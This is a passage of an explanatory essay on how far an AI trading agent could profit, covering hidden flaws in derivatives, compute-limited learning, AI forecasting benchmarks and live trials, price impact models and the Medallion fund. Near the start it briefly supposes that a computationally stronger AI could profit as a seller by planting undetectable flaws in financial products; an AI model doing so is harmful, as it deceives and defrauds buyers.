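Derivatives of the first kind protect buyers if the seller is honest, but if the seller has secretly rigged them, they are worse than buying the loans directly. The second kind is closer to the products banks sell and still protects buyers fairly well when the seller cheats.

This result is more relevant to real markets than Maymin's because it doesn't rely on rare worst cases. It assumes that planted clusters are hard to find in typical portfolios, which is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP and could be false. The paper gives no evidence that sellers actually planted such clusters, and evidence would be hard to get, since in some versions of the model buyers can't prove tampering even after the loans default. Arora and colleagues show that sellers could design tamper-proof products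 in their simple setting.

An agent with more computing power than other buyers might detect some of these flaws and refuse to buy. It might have a larger advantage as a seller, since planting such a flaw takes far less computation than finding one.

### Measuring what a limited trader can learn

*Epiplexity*, short for "epistemic complexity", measures the structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) introduced the measure, and *Financial Epiplexity* (Noguer i Alonso, 2026) applied it to markets.

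The measure starts by describing a set of data in two parts:

total length = bits that describe a model + bits that describe the data, given the model.

A trader looks for a model its computer can handle that minimizes the combined length of two descriptions, one of the model and one of the data encoded using the model. Epiplexity is the length of the first description for that model. The second description contains what the trader still can't predict. A series of fair coin flips has almost no epiplexity because no model shortens the description, and encoding the flips takes one bit each.

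A model's profitability depends on how much it shortens the total description length, including its own, compared with a simple benchmark, so a large model isn't necessarily profitable. Suppose the market is equally likely to be in one of two states each day, and an indicator identifies the state correctly 60% of the time. The indicator saves 0.029 bits a day. If the model that uses it takes 50 bits to describe, the trader needs 1,721 trading days of data, almost seven years, before the savings offset the model's length.

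Noguer i Alonso shows that this saving caps the expected growth of a trader's wealth above the benchmark, apart from an allowance for the length of the trading program. The proof assumes that one bit of improvement in the forecast can at most double the trader's wealth, as in Kelly's horse races. Unlike Barron and Cover's bound, which includes all the information in a signal, this one includes only what the trader's computer can find.

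The required savings are small. A Sharpe ratio of 3 takes at least 0.026 bits a day, and the LessWrong reader's 2% a day takes about 0.029. Trading costs and price impact raise these requirements, and some of what a trader learns about the state of the market may be of little use for predicting returns.

More computing power can even reduce epiplexity. If a short formula generates prices, a trader with a small computer may find no pattern in them. With a larger computer, the trader may find hundreds of partial patterns, which take many bits to describe. With a still larger one, the trader may find the formula itself, which takes only a few lines to describe and gives better forecasts than the partial patterns.

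Noguer i Alonso uses no market data, so the paper provides a unit of measurement but no evidence about how many bits real prices contain. The result also depends on the benchmark, data and computing budget, and a researcher could try many ways of presenting the data until one appeared to contain structure.

### When a bigger computer helps

Extra computing power helps most when there is enough data to confirm a pattern but finding it takes a very long search. Suppose 100 unrelated indicators each point up or down at random every day. The next day's price tends to rise if an even number of a certain ten indicators point down, and to fall otherwise. This rule is right on 60% of days. No single indicator or group of nine helps predict the price, so a trader can't find the rule one indicator at a time.

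There are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten indicators from 100. Over ten years, or about 2,500 trading days, the right group should be correct on about 1,500 days. The luckiest of the wrong groups should be correct on about 1,430, so the right one will almost certainly stand out. A computer that checks a billion daily predictions a second would need about 500 days to test every group. A fund with a thousand such computers can do it in half a day, and may be the only one that knows the pattern.

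With 1,000 indicators instead of 100, about 16 years of data would be enough to identify the right group, but the thousand computers would need about 33 million years to test every group. A method that avoided most of the tests would help far more than faster hardware. Greater intelligence could matter most in finding such a method, and no general theorem rules one out for the patterns that real markets contain.

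If the price moves by fair coin flips instead, the luckiest group in the first search will still be right on about 1,430 of the 2,500 days, but it will earn nothing afterward. A bigger computer can't help, because the data contain no information about the next move.

Traders often can't tell whether price moves are random or follow a pattern that takes too much computing power to find. Suppose a program generates each day's move from a secret 256-bit number. Anyone who knew the number could predict every move, but finding it by trial and error would mean testing up to about 10^77 possibilities. If the program is well designed, its output passes every practical test of randomness.

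## When accurate forecasts lose money

An agent can also try to profit by forecasting events instead of finding patterns in past prices. AI systems now forecast elections, wars and economic figures about as well as the best human forecasters. But the price of a contract on an event usually reflects a good forecast already, and a trader with a better forecast can still lose money by betting the wrong amounts or paying too much to trade.

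### Machines against professional forecasters

In the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest on the forecasting platform Metaculus, people and AI systems forecast about fifty questions, such as who will win Nepal's elections. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that people took the first two places in spring 2026 and an AI from the company Preseen came third. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by de Neufville, who works with Preseen, reports that a bot called laertes led the summer Cup on August 20 and that bots held three of the top five places. AI systems finished that Cup in the top two places in September. *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (AFP, 2026) reports that no AI had won the Cup before. However, luck can strongly affect rankings based on about fifty questions, and the fall Cup doesn't end until January 1, 2027.

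The second contest is a better measure of skill. Developers enter bots in a seasonal tournament, and professional forecasters chosen by Metaculus answer some of the same questions (Metaculus, *FutureEval*, 2026). Metaculus then compares a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best bots. The table gives the bots' average score per question against the professionals, taken from Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026). A score of zero means the teams did equally well.

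| Season | Bots' score against professionals |
| --- | --- |
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The last result is a statistical tie. If the two teams were equally good, luck alone would produce a gap at least this large more than nine times in ten. The best individual people still had a small lead, with four of the ten professionals ranking above every bot. Most bots were much weaker than the top ten, and a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

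### Equal to people, but not better than prices

To make money, an agent has to forecast more accurately than the market price, which is harder than matching a good human forecaster. ForecastBench, an ongoing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records. In July 2026, the institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the best systems had probably matched the superforecasters.

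Some ForecastBench questions come from markets, and the forecasters see the current market price before they answer. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) compared their answers with that price. By August 11, ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters, and 442 of them had scored worse than the price they were given. None of the others did reliably better than the price once Dominus allowed for the number of forecasters tested. A bot called Cassi and the superforecasters' median forecast came closest.

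### Order books, spreads and fees

On prediction markets such as Kalshi and Polymarket, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. Both exchanges use an order book, a list of offers to buy or sell at stated prices. Suppose the highest offer to buy a contract is 39 cents (the bid) and the lowest offer to sell one is 41 cents (the ask). A trader who buys a contract and immediately sells it loses the 2-cent difference, called the bid-ask spread.

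The spread makes small edges unprofitable. An agent that knows the true probability is 40.5% has a better forecast than the 40-cent midpoint, but it would lose half a cent on average by buying at 41 cents and a cent and a half by selling at 39.

A patient trader can avoid paying the spread by bidding 39 cents and waiting for a seller, but the seller may know something the trader doesn't. If the contract concerns the next inflation figure, the fastest readers of the official release will sell to anyone whose bid is now too high. Only a limited number of contracts are also available at each price, so a large order costs more per contract than a small one.

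Exchanges charge fees as well. In a live trial described below, Gu and colleagues paid Kalshi $26.31 to trade 2,657 contracts, or about one cent each. On a 40-cent contract, a one-cent fee cancels a 2.5% expected return.

### Losing with the better forecast

A forecaster can be more accurate than the market and still lose money, even with no spread or fees. Gu and colleagues show this with an event that has three possible outcomes.

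| | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forecast | 64% | 32% | 4% |
| Price | 80 cents | 10 cents | 10 cents |
| True probability | 10% | 10% | 80% |

Both the forecaster and the market are badly wrong, but the forecaster is slightly less so. Its squared errors against the true probabilities add up to 0.918 and the market's to 0.980, so the forecaster has the better expected Brier score.

Now suppose the forecaster uses Kelly staking and divides each dollar in proportion to its forecast. Spending 64 cents on A, 32 on B and 4 on C buys 0.8, 3.2 and 0.4 contracts. The expected payout is

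0.1 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 3.2 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.72,

a loss of 28 cents per dollar. The forecaster put only 4 cents on the outcome that happens 80% of the time. Log loss penalizes that mistake much more heavily than the Brier score does, and by log loss the forecaster is worse than the market. A Kelly bettor's growth depends on log loss, so a better Brier score doesn't protect it.

A forecaster can also lose money by betting only on the outcome where it disagrees most with the market. In another of their examples, the forecast for the three outcomes is 61%, 39% and 0%, the prices are 10, 89 and 1 cents, and the true probabilities are 5%, 10% and 85%. The forecaster again has a better Brier score than the market, mainly because the second contract is so overpriced. But it disagrees with the market by 51 points on the first outcome and 50 on the second, so it bets only on the first and pays 10 cents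 for a contract worth 5.

A forecast can also make money when it is further from the truth than the market price is, as long as the forecast and the truth are on the same side of that price.

### Where the profit comes from

Gu and colleagues found a betting rule that avoids such losses, and a formula that explains its profit. The formula is easiest to derive for a single yes-or-no contract. Let q be the price, p the forecaster's probability, and y the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The forecaster's Brier score is (y − p)² and the market's is (y − q)².

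Under the rule, the forecaster buys 2(p − q) contracts, or bets against the event if this number is negative. Each contract costs q and pays y, so the profit is 2(p − q)(y − q). Expanding the squares shows that

2(p − q)(y − q) = [(y − q)² − (y − p)²] + (p − q)².

The bracket is the score gap, the amount by which the forecaster's Brier score is better than the market's. The last term, the divergence, measures how far the forecast is from the price. The equation holds whichever result occurs, so it also holds on average. Subtracting the extra cost of buying contracts at worse prices than q gives

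expected profit = score gap + divergence − liquidity loss.

Suppose the price is 40 cents and the forecast is 60%. If we multiply the rule's amounts by 1,000 to make them realistic, the forecaster buys 400 contracts for $160. The table shows the expected profit before any liquidity loss.

| True probability | Score gap | Divergence | Expected profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 55% | +$20 | +$40 | +$60 |
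| 50% | $0 | +$40 | +$40 |
| 45% | −$20 | +$40 | +$20 |
| 40% | −$40 | +$40 | $0 |
| 35% | −$60 | +$40 | −$20 |

Suppose a market price implies a 40% probability, and a forecaster who estimates 60% buys at that price. The bet makes money on average if the true probability is above 40%, but the forecast is closer to the truth than the price only if the true probability is above 50%. Between 40% and 50%, the forecaster makes money on average despite being less accurate than the market.

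A lack of liquidity can turn an expected profit into an expected loss. Suppose only 100 contracts are on sale at 40 cents, and the next three lots of 100 cost 41, 42 and 43 cents per contract. A forecaster who buys all 400 pays $6 more than if every contract had cost 40 cents. If the true probability is 41%, the purchase has an expected loss of $2 instead of an expected profit of $4.

Disagreeing with the market earns nothing by itself, although the divergence can look like a bonus for doing so. Suppose the price of 40 cents is exactly right and a forecaster keeps guessing 50% or 30% at random. Each bet has a divergence of $10 and a score gap of −$10, so the expected profit is zero before costs and negative after them.

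Some prediction markets replace the order book with an automated market maker, a program that quotes a price for any number of contracts and raises it as people buy. In the version that matches the Brier score, buying the 400 contracts moves the price steadily from 40 cents to 60, so they cost 50 cents on average. That is $40 more in total than buying them all at 40 cents. The extra $40 exactly cancels the divergence, so the forecaster's expected profit equals the score gap. In such a market, a forecaster that trades this way makes money on average only if it has the better score.

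Gu and colleagues also prove that their rule is essentially the only one that guarantees an expected profit, before costs, whenever the forecast has the better score. With a single yes-or-no contract, this is almost obvious, because any bet on the same side of the price as the forecast has this guarantee. The result matters when there are three or more outcomes. In the first example above, the rule gives an expected profit where Kelly staking loses 28%. But the rule doesn't maximize profit or limit risk.

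### Eighteen versions of AI models

Gu and colleagues tested the rule on forecasts from AI models, building on Prophet Arena, a benchmark in which models forecast events that people bet real money on. They report that in earlier Prophet Arena results, every AI agent that traded on its forecasts lost money, even though several had better accuracy scores than the market.

The new test used 94,453 forecasts for events on Kalshi and Polymarket, including sports, politics, economics and cryptocurrency. The forecasts came from 18 versions of AI models, some of them the same model with different instructions. The table uses letters to tell these apart. Gu and colleagues paired each forecast with the bid and ask prices at the time and simulated the bets. The amounts are in dollars per $100 spent, using the Brier rule.

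| Model | Score gap | Divergence | Return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (B) | +11.7 | +27.2 | +38.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | +12.3 | +16.7 | +29.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +10.9 | +15.9 | +26.7 |
| GPT-5.5 (B) | −15.4 | +32.2 | +16.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | −65.0 | +64.8 | −0.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −52.4 | +45.6 | −6.8 |

Five of the 18 versions scored significantly better than the market, and they returned between 26% and 39%. Another five made money with worse scores than the market, though only GPT-5.5 (B) did so by a statistically significant amount. The other eight lost up to 6.8%. Older models did worse. In a separate set of 12, ten lost between 4% and 13%, even when each used whichever of three betting rules suited it best.

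The sizes of the bets mattered about as much as the forecasts. If they had bet the same amount on every contract, the five best forecasters would have earned only 2% to 9%. Kelly staking wiped out the bankrolls of Gemini 3.1 Pro (B) and Claude Fable 5. It gained GPT-5.6 Sol more than 1,200%, but the confidence interval runs from an almost total loss to a gain of over 200 million percent.

Good calibration didn't guarantee a profit either. A forecaster is well calibrated if events it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Among the older models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was much better calibrated than DeepSeek R1 but lost more, 8.1% against 5.4%. The comparison is rough because the two didn't forecast all the same events. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was one of seven models that were right in more than half of their small disagreements with the market, but in less than 30% of disagreements of about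 50 percentage points. Errors in large disagreements are especially damaging under the Brier rule, which requires the largest bets on them.

The simulation also let the models buy any amount at the displayed price. In one case, a contract on whether Dallas would get more than 2 inches of rain in January 2026 cost 98 cents a week before the month ended. Gemini 3 read weather reports showing less than half an inch so far and put the chance at 22%. It also noticed that market prices implied a higher chance of more than 3 inches than of more than 2, which is impossible. Betting against more than 2 inches at 5 cents returned 1,900%. Prices this odd usually mean few people are trading, so a real bettor might have found only a handful of contracts at 5 cents.

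### A month on Kalshi

Gu and colleagues then gave Gemini 3 a real Kalshi account with $200 for 26 days in April and May 2026. Every two hours, the agent looked for markets that would close within 2 to 14 days, searched the web and gave a probability, and software placed the orders. The agent stayed out of markets on whether someone would say a particular word, a type that models forecast poorly.

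The account grew 80.3% after fees, to $360.67. That is about 2.3% a day, slightly more than the LessWrong reader's figure for an artificial general intelligence, but the account was very small. Without the three best and three worst trades, the return was 24.2%.

Gu and colleagues describe two cases in which the agent, trading live, had apparently read the rules more carefully than other traders. The first was in late March, before the 26-day trial. The contract paid out if the US oil reserve was above 415 million barrels on April 1. The reserve had held 415.44 million for weeks, but the contract had fallen to 12 cents after the government announced a large release. Gemini found that the official count is made at 7 a.m. on Fridays, and that the government had awarded the first contracts for the release only that Friday. The agent bought 81 contracts and sold them the next day at 87 cents.

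The other contract was on whether the president would sign an executive order between April 19 and 25. Many traders apparently had in mind an order signed on April 18. The agent bet that the president would not sign one between those dates and made $19.23.

Each of these trades has a clear reason behind it, which makes it more believable that the agent had an edge. But the trial is weak statistical evidence. Gu and colleagues report a Sharpe ratio of 3.35, which over 26 days gives a t-statistic of about 0.9 by the formula used for shares. Their 90% confidence interval, from 0.90 to 6.12, is much narrower than that formula implies. One of the five authors works for Kalshi's research arm, and Kalshi benefits if people believe they can profit by trading there. Gu and colleagues present the trial only as a check that the rule can stay profitable after real trading costs.

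The trial also provides little evidence about larger accounts. Kalshi filled 236 of the agent's 396 orders, and the agent often got only part of the amount it ordered, even though the account held a few hundred dollars.

An accurate forecaster can also lose money because of how an exchange words its contracts. Kalshi ran a market on which AI model would be "top-ranked" on April 30 without naming the ranking. Gu and colleagues excluded it because someone could predict every published ranking correctly and still lose, depending on which one Kalshi chose.

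### Who makes the money

Most people who trade on prediction markets lose money. In a Bloomberg analysis of Polymarket accounts active since the start of 2025, republished by The Edge Singapore, more than 100,000 accounts had lost at least $1,000, almost twice as many as had made that much. A small number of accounts that appeared to be bots took most of the profits, while everyone else lost a combined $131 million.

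The economist Joshua Della Vedova studied 222 million trades to find out why accurate forecasts can lose money, and Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?* summarizes the results. Ordinary traders lost money even though they picked the winning side 51.3% of the time, while automated traders made $133 million picking it 49.9% of the time.

A trader can win more than half of their bets and still lose money by paying too much for them. Suppose each contract pays $1 if the bet wins and nothing otherwise. A trader who wins 51.3% of bets at an average price of 54 cents loses an average of 2.7 cents per contract, while one who wins 49.9% at 47 cents gains 2.9 cents.

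Della Vedova attributes about 70% of the bots' advantage to timing. On average, the bots bought more than eight days before the result, while casual traders bought about three days before it, often after the price had moved. The rest of the advantage came from better order placement, including earning the spread instead of paying it.

Picking the winning side is a poor measure of forecasting skill, so Della Vedova goes too far in concluding that execution rather than forecasting determines who profits. If prices are accurate, anyone can be right 95% of the time by buying contracts at 95 cents. Della Vedova also counts buying at 50 cents before the price rises to 85 as good execution, but a trader who does this regularly may be forecasting the rise.

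Other evidence is more consistent with skill. *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?* (2026), by Pat Akey, Vincent Grégoire, Nicolas Harvie and Charles Martineau, examined 588 million Polymarket trades. According to a summary, about one in five losing traders had picked the right direction but lost money mainly because they traded at bad prices. The trade publication InGame reports that contracts bought by the top 2% of Polymarket traders paid 8 to 15 cents more on average than they had cost. If the traders were ranked on those same trades, luck would explain part of that gap.

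Earning the spread requires little insight into the event, but the trader has to avoid losing too much to people who know more. Bartlett (2026), in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, measured this risk in 41.6 million Kalshi trades. Market makers, who quote prices to both buyers and sellers, earned twice as much per contract in "single-name" markets as in broad ones, even though informed traders moved prices more in the single-name markets. Other traders bet too much on "yes" in markets that usually ended in "no", and their losses more than covered what the market makers lost to informed traders.

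### Training a model to be right

An AI agent can also lose money because its training rewarded the wrong kind of accuracy. In *The Losing Winner*, Jang, Kim and Zhang (2025) trained a small language model to predict whether Bitcoin would rise, fall or stay about level the next day. The model saw past prices, trading volumes and common technical indicators. During training, it earned a point for each correct answer and nothing for a wrong one.

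Training made the model's predictions significantly more accurate, but the model earned less in simulated trading than it had before. Jang and colleagues attribute this to the reward, which did not depend on how far the price moved. A model that correctly predicts nine rises of 1% and then misses a fall of 15% has been right 90% of the time but has lost money. The experiment covered one asset and a model with only 3 billion parameters, so it shows that this can happen but gives little evidence of how often it does.

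Training a model to give good probabilities avoids part of the problem, because a trader can compare a probability with a price. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a 14-billion-parameter model trained on the results of prediction-market questions and related news headlines. It matched or beat much larger models of the time in accuracy, and its probabilities became much better calibrated. In simulated trading on Polymarket, its bets returned more than 10%.

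## How trading on a forecast moves the price

As on prediction markets, a large order to buy shares costs more per share than a small one. Dealers who notice heavy buying may raise their prices because they suspect that someone has good news. This price impact hardly matters to someone buying 100 shares, but it limits what anyone can earn from a forecast, even one that is always right.

### A trader who knows the exact value

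Kyle (1985), in *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading*, calculated how much a perfectly informed trader can expect to make. In the simplest version of the model, an insider knows that a share will be worth v and places one order for x shares. Noise traders order u shares in total, for reasons unrelated to the value. A market maker sees only the total order, x + u, and fills it at a single price. Competition from other dealers keeps that price equal to the best estimate of the share's value, so the market maker breaks even on average.

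To everyone except the insider, v is a random number from a bell curve with mean p₀ and standard deviation σ_v. The noise order u also follows a bell curve, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ_u. A large buy order is a sign of good news, so the price rises with the total order:

p = p₀ + λ(x + u).

Economists call λ "Kyle's lambda". It is the amount by which each extra share ordered raises the price. Noise orders average zero, so the insider's expected profit is

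(v − p₀ − λx) × x.

A larger order earns less on each share. Total profit is highest at x = (v − p₀)/(2λ), an order that on average moves the price halfway from p₀ to v.

The market maker knows that the insider trades this way. The best estimate of v rises with the total order at a rate equal to the covariance of the two divided by the variance of the order. With β standing for 1/(2λ), this gives

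λ = βσ_v²/(β²σ_v² + σ_u²),

and solving for λ gives σ_v/(2σ_u). The insider's expected profit, averaged over all values of v, is then

σ_v²/(4λ) = ½ σ_v σ_u.

Suppose a share's expected value is $50 with a standard deviation of $5, and noise orders have a standard deviation of 100,000 shares. Then λ is $0.000025, so an order for 1,000 shares raises the price by 2.5 cents.

| True value | Insider's order | Average price paid | Expected profit |
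| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $50 | 0 | – | $0 |
| $52 | 40,000 | $51.00 | $40,000 |
| $55 | 100,000 | $52.50 | $250,000 |
| $60 | 200,000 | $55.00 | $1,000,000 |

If the share is worth $55 and the insider buys 200,000 shares instead of 100,000, the average price is $55 and the expected profit is zero. Over all possible share values, the insider makes an average of ½ × $5 × 100,000, or $250,000. More money wouldn't raise this profit, because the insider can already afford the best order.

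An insider might try to mislead the market maker, for example by sometimes selling before good news. Monteiro and Tourky (2026), in *The one-period Kyle model has one equilibrium*, prove that no strategy can make the noise traders lose more than ½σ_vσ_u on average if the market maker prices each total order correctly. Since the market maker breaks even on average, the insider's average profit can't exceed this amount either.

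The proof of the cap is short. Measure v from its mean in units of σ_v, and u in units of σ_u, so that each has a variance of 1. Let M be the market maker's price on the same scale as v. The noise traders pay M for u shares worth v each, so their expected loss is E[u(M − v)]. This equals E[uM], because u and v are independent. Since M is the best estimate of v from the total order, E[vM] = E[M²], and the average square of 2M − v is 4E[M²] − 4E[vM] + 1 = 1. An average of squares can't be negative, so

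0 ≤ E[(2M − v − u)²] = 1 + 1 − 4E[uM].

The expected loss E[uM] is therefore at most ½, which is ½σ_vσ_u in dollars.

This cap assumes that the market maker knows how well informed the insider is. Suppose the market maker thinks the insider's forecasts have a standard deviation of only $2.50, when the insider actually knows the value exactly. The market maker then sets λ half as high, and the insider makes $500,000 on average. Of that, $375,000 comes from the market maker, who will presumably raise λ after noticing the loss. An agent that suddenly became much better at forecasting could therefore earn more than the cap until dealers noticed and adjusted.

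For an agent with imperfect forecasts, the standard deviation of the forecasts replaces σ_v in the formula. If the forecasts explain a quarter of the variance in the share's value, their standard deviation is $2.50 and the agent earns $125,000 on average. Perfect knowledge would only double that profit.

### Many chances to trade

*Liquidity Premium and Investment Horizons* (2026) shows that the insider leaves some information unused, so half of the original variance remains after a single round of trading. In the example, the market's uncertainty about the value falls from $5 to about $3.54.

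An insider with more time can trade on the rest. Kyle also modeled a series of auctions, which *Is Kyle's equilibrium model stable?* (2023) restates. In each auction, the insider decides how aggressively to trade on the remaining gap between price and value, and the noise orders hide the insider's orders. As the same amount of noise trading is spread over more auctions, the insider's expected profit approaches σ_vσ_u, or $500,000 in the example. In that limit, the price reaches the true value by the end of trading, so the insider has no gap left to trade on.

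More time raises the insider's profit much more if it brings new information. An insider who learned a new secret of this kind every trading day, and had one auction to use it in, would make about $63 million a year. But the daily profit would stay at $250,000 however rich the insider became, because noise trading doesn't grow with the insider's wealth.

### The square-root law

In Kyle's model, an order four times as large moves the price four times as far. Real orders seem to follow a different rule. Large investors split an order into many small ones and execute them over hours or days, and researchers call the whole a metaorder. Its average impact is approximately

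impact = Yσ√(Q/V),

where Q is the size of the metaorder, V is the daily trading volume, σ is the daily volatility (the standard deviation of daily returns) and Y is a constant, usually between 0.5 and 1. If σ is 2% and Y is 1, buying 1% of the daily volume raises the price by 0.2%. Buying 4% raises it by 0.4%.

According to this formula, spreading a trade over more days doesn't reduce its impact. Over four days, the volume is four times as large as over one day, which halves the impact, but the volatility is twice as large, which doubles it again.

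In *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact*, Vasaikar (2026) tested the law on Apple shares, using about half a billion events from Nasdaq's record of orders and trades over 178 days. The record doesn't name the traders, so Vasaikar treated any run of at least a minute in which one side clearly dominated as a metaorder, and found 1,012 of these in the first 20 days. The best-fitting power of Q was 0.50, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.32 to 0.66. The interval excludes a power of 1, which would make impact proportional to size, but is too wide to show that the power is exactly 0.5. Y was 0.69, or 0.34 after correcting for metaorders that mixed several people's trades.

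In 86% of the runs, the price moved in the direction of the trades. When Vasaikar assigned directions at random, the share fell to about half. The test shows that prices tend to rise when traders buy, but some of the buyers may have been reacting to news that would have raised the price anyway.

*Generating realistic metaorders from public data* (2025) assigned public trades in European share-index futures to imaginary traders, which produced about 3 million artificial metaorders. The square-root law held across a 10,000-fold range of order sizes. For orders below about five millionths of the daily volume, the data were noisy, and impact may be proportional to size.

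*The "double" square-root law* (2025) uses Tokyo Stock Exchange data that show which trader placed each order. It reports that scrambling the traders' identities, which created metaorders nobody had planned, left the measured impact unchanged. The paper presents this as its main evidence that the square-root law arises mechanically from how markets absorb orders and doesn't depend on what the buyer knows. If so, an agent can't escape price impact by disguising its identity or its reasons for trading.

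Researchers still disagree about why the law holds. In 2026 J. F. Bonart argued that it follows almost automatically from the randomness of prices. After n random steps, a price is typically about √n steps from where it started, so four times as many trades move it twice as far. *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law* (2026) objects that this is a typical distance in either direction, whereas impact is an average movement in the direction of the order. A price moved by fair coin flips also typically ends up about √n steps away, but its average movement is zero, so Bonart's argument doesn't explain why a buy order raises the price. The objection seems right, but it doesn't affect the measurements that support the law.

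### The best size for one trade

The law implies a best size for each trade. Suppose an agent correctly judges that a share is worth 1% more than its price. The share's daily volatility is 2%, its daily trading volume is $100 million, and Y is 1.

The agent doesn't pay the full impact on the whole order, because it buys the first shares before the price has moved much. *On Bonart's interpretation* notes that the price also follows a square root while the order is under way. The average of √x between 0 and 1 is two thirds, so the average cost is two thirds of the final impact. With e for the edge, the expected profit from buying Q dollars' worth is

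Q × (e − ⅔Yσ√(Q/V)).

The slope of this expression is e − Yσ√(Q/V), which is zero when the final impact equals the edge. The agent should therefore keep buying until its own orders have pushed the price up to the share's true value. (Kyle's insider stops halfway because the whole order goes through at the final price.) The best size and the profit are

Q = V × (e/(Yσ))² and profit = e³V/(3Y²σ²).

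With these numbers, e/(Yσ) is one half. The best order is a quarter of the daily volume, or $25 million, and the expected profit is about $83,000.

| Order | Final impact | Average cost | Expected profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1 million | 0.20% | 0.13% | $8,700 |
| $10 million | 0.63% | 0.42% | $57,800 |
| $25 million | 1.00% | 0.67% | $83,300 |
| $40 million | 1.26% | 0.84% | $62,700 |
| $56 million | 1.50% | 1.00% | about $0 |
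| $100 million | 2.00% | 1.33% | −$333,300 |

An agent with $25 billion can't make more from this trade than one with $25 million. The trade's rate of return also falls as the order grows, from 0.87% on $1 million to 0.33% on $25 million.

A better forecast raises the limit on profit steeply. Doubling the edge to 2% makes the best order four times as large and doubles the profit per dollar traded, so the total profit is eight times as high, at about $667,000. Profit falls just as steeply as the edge shrinks, and a trade with an edge of 0.1% would earn only $83.

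These figures assume the agent can later sell the shares at their true value without moving the price. If selling costs as much as buying, the most profitable order falls to $6.25 million and the profit to about $21,000.

They also rely on the law outside the range of most of the evidence. The average impacts in Vasaikar's study correspond to orders of roughly 0.1% to 0.7% of the daily volume, and researchers have tested the law much less on orders as large as a quarter of it. Other traders would almost certainly notice a buyer that large. With a 2% edge, the best order equals the entire daily volume, where the formula is little more than a guess. The profit is also inversely proportional to the square of Y. At Vasaikar's 0.69, the same 1% edge would earn about $175,000. At the corrected 0.34, the best order would be more than twice the daily volume, too large for the formula to be reliable.

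### Why good funds stop growing

A strategy's capacity is the amount of money it can employ before price impact and competition remove its profit. *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets* (Jonathan Berk and Richard Green, 2004) uses this idea to explain why investors in skillfully managed funds don't beat the market. Investors give more money to managers with good records, and the extra money makes each manager's trades less profitable. The inflow stops when investors expect no excess return after fees.

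Suppose a manager can beat the market by 5% a year with a tiny fund, and each additional $1 billion reduces that margin by one percentage point. If the manager charges 2.5%, investors add money until the fund reaches $2.5 billion. The trades then beat the market by 2.5%, or $62.5 million a year, and the fee takes all of it. That $62.5 million is also the most the strategy can earn above the market at any size, and at $5 billion it would only match the market.

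A fund can therefore have a real edge that never shows up in its investors' returns. But the theory predicts that such funds beat the market before fees, and the mutual funds that Jensen studied in the 1960s did not, so a hidden edge of this kind doesn't explain their managers' results.

*Limited profit in predictable stock markets* (Rothenstein and Pawelzik, 2004) uses a simulated market to test the limit on a trader's profit. Each agent in the market predicts returns from past returns by its own simple rule, and at every step a new agent with a random rule replaces the poorest one. An ideal trader with unlimited money knows every rule and every order, so it can calculate exactly how the price will respond to any trade it makes.

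If the ideal trader invests M out of the market's total cash, M_tot, its profit as a share of that cash is

P = (M/M_tot) × r(M),

where r(M) is the return after the market has reacted to the trade. Suppose the price would otherwise rise by 2%, and investing 1% of the cash reduces the rise by one percentage point. The trader does best by investing 1%. It earns 1% on that, which is 0.01% of the market's cash, despite perfect foresight.

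In the simulations, the ideal trader's best profit averaged less than 1% of the cash per step with 1,000 agents, and less than 0.1% with 20,000. Replacing the poorest agents instead of random ones cut the profit by more than half. Rothenstein and Pawelzik suggest the profit may shrink in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of agents, and so approach zero in a very large market.

The profit would vanish only as a share of the market, though. If each agent brings the same amount of cash, the total cash grows in proportion to N, and the profit in dollars still grows in proportion to √N. Even 0.1% per step isn't necessarily small. If a step were a day, a trader taking 0.1% of the remaining cash each time would have more than a fifth of the cash within a year. The model couldn't show what would happen then, because Rothenstein and Pawelzik undid the ideal trader's effect on the market after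 every step.

### The Medallion fund

The best trading record that outsiders know in detail belongs to Medallion, a fund run by the American firm Renaissance Technologies. *Medallion Fund: The Ultimate Counterexample?* (2020), by the finance professor Bradford Cornell, examines this record using figures from a book by the journalist Gregory Zuckerman. *Famed Medallion Fund “Stretches ... Explanation to the Limit,” Professor Claims* (Whyte, 2020) reports Cornell's finding that the fund's returns before fees averaged 66% a year from 1988 to 2018, with no losing year.

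At those returns, $100 would have become almost $400 million. The same sum in US shares would have become $1,910. Cornell also calculated that an investor who knew in advance whether shares would do well each month, and held Treasury bills whenever they wouldn't, would have ended with only $331,288.

Medallion did this without being right very often. Robert Mercer, one of its former chief executives, reportedly told a friend that the fund was right on 50.75% of its trades. On even-money bets, that is an average gain of 1.5 cents per dollar. Over a million independent bets, the expected total gain is 15 standard deviations above zero, so a losing year would be extremely unlikely. Medallion held thousands of positions at a time, none for more than a week or two, whereas Cornell's imaginary investor, with perfect monthly foresight, made only 372 decisions in 31 years.

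Cornell found no convincing explanation for the returns and called them the ultimate counterexample to market efficiency. The returns are strong evidence that a trader can keep a large edge for decades, but they don't show that the trader's profits can grow without limit, because nobody could have turned $100 into $400 million by leaving it in the fund.

*Is the annualized compounded return of Medallion over 35%?* (Guo and Liu, 2024) lists Medallion's size and profit for each year. The table gives the before-fee figures for every fifth year from 1993.

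| Year | Fund size | Trading profit | Return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1993 | $122 million | $66 million | 54% |
| 1998 | $1.1 billion | $628 million | 57% |
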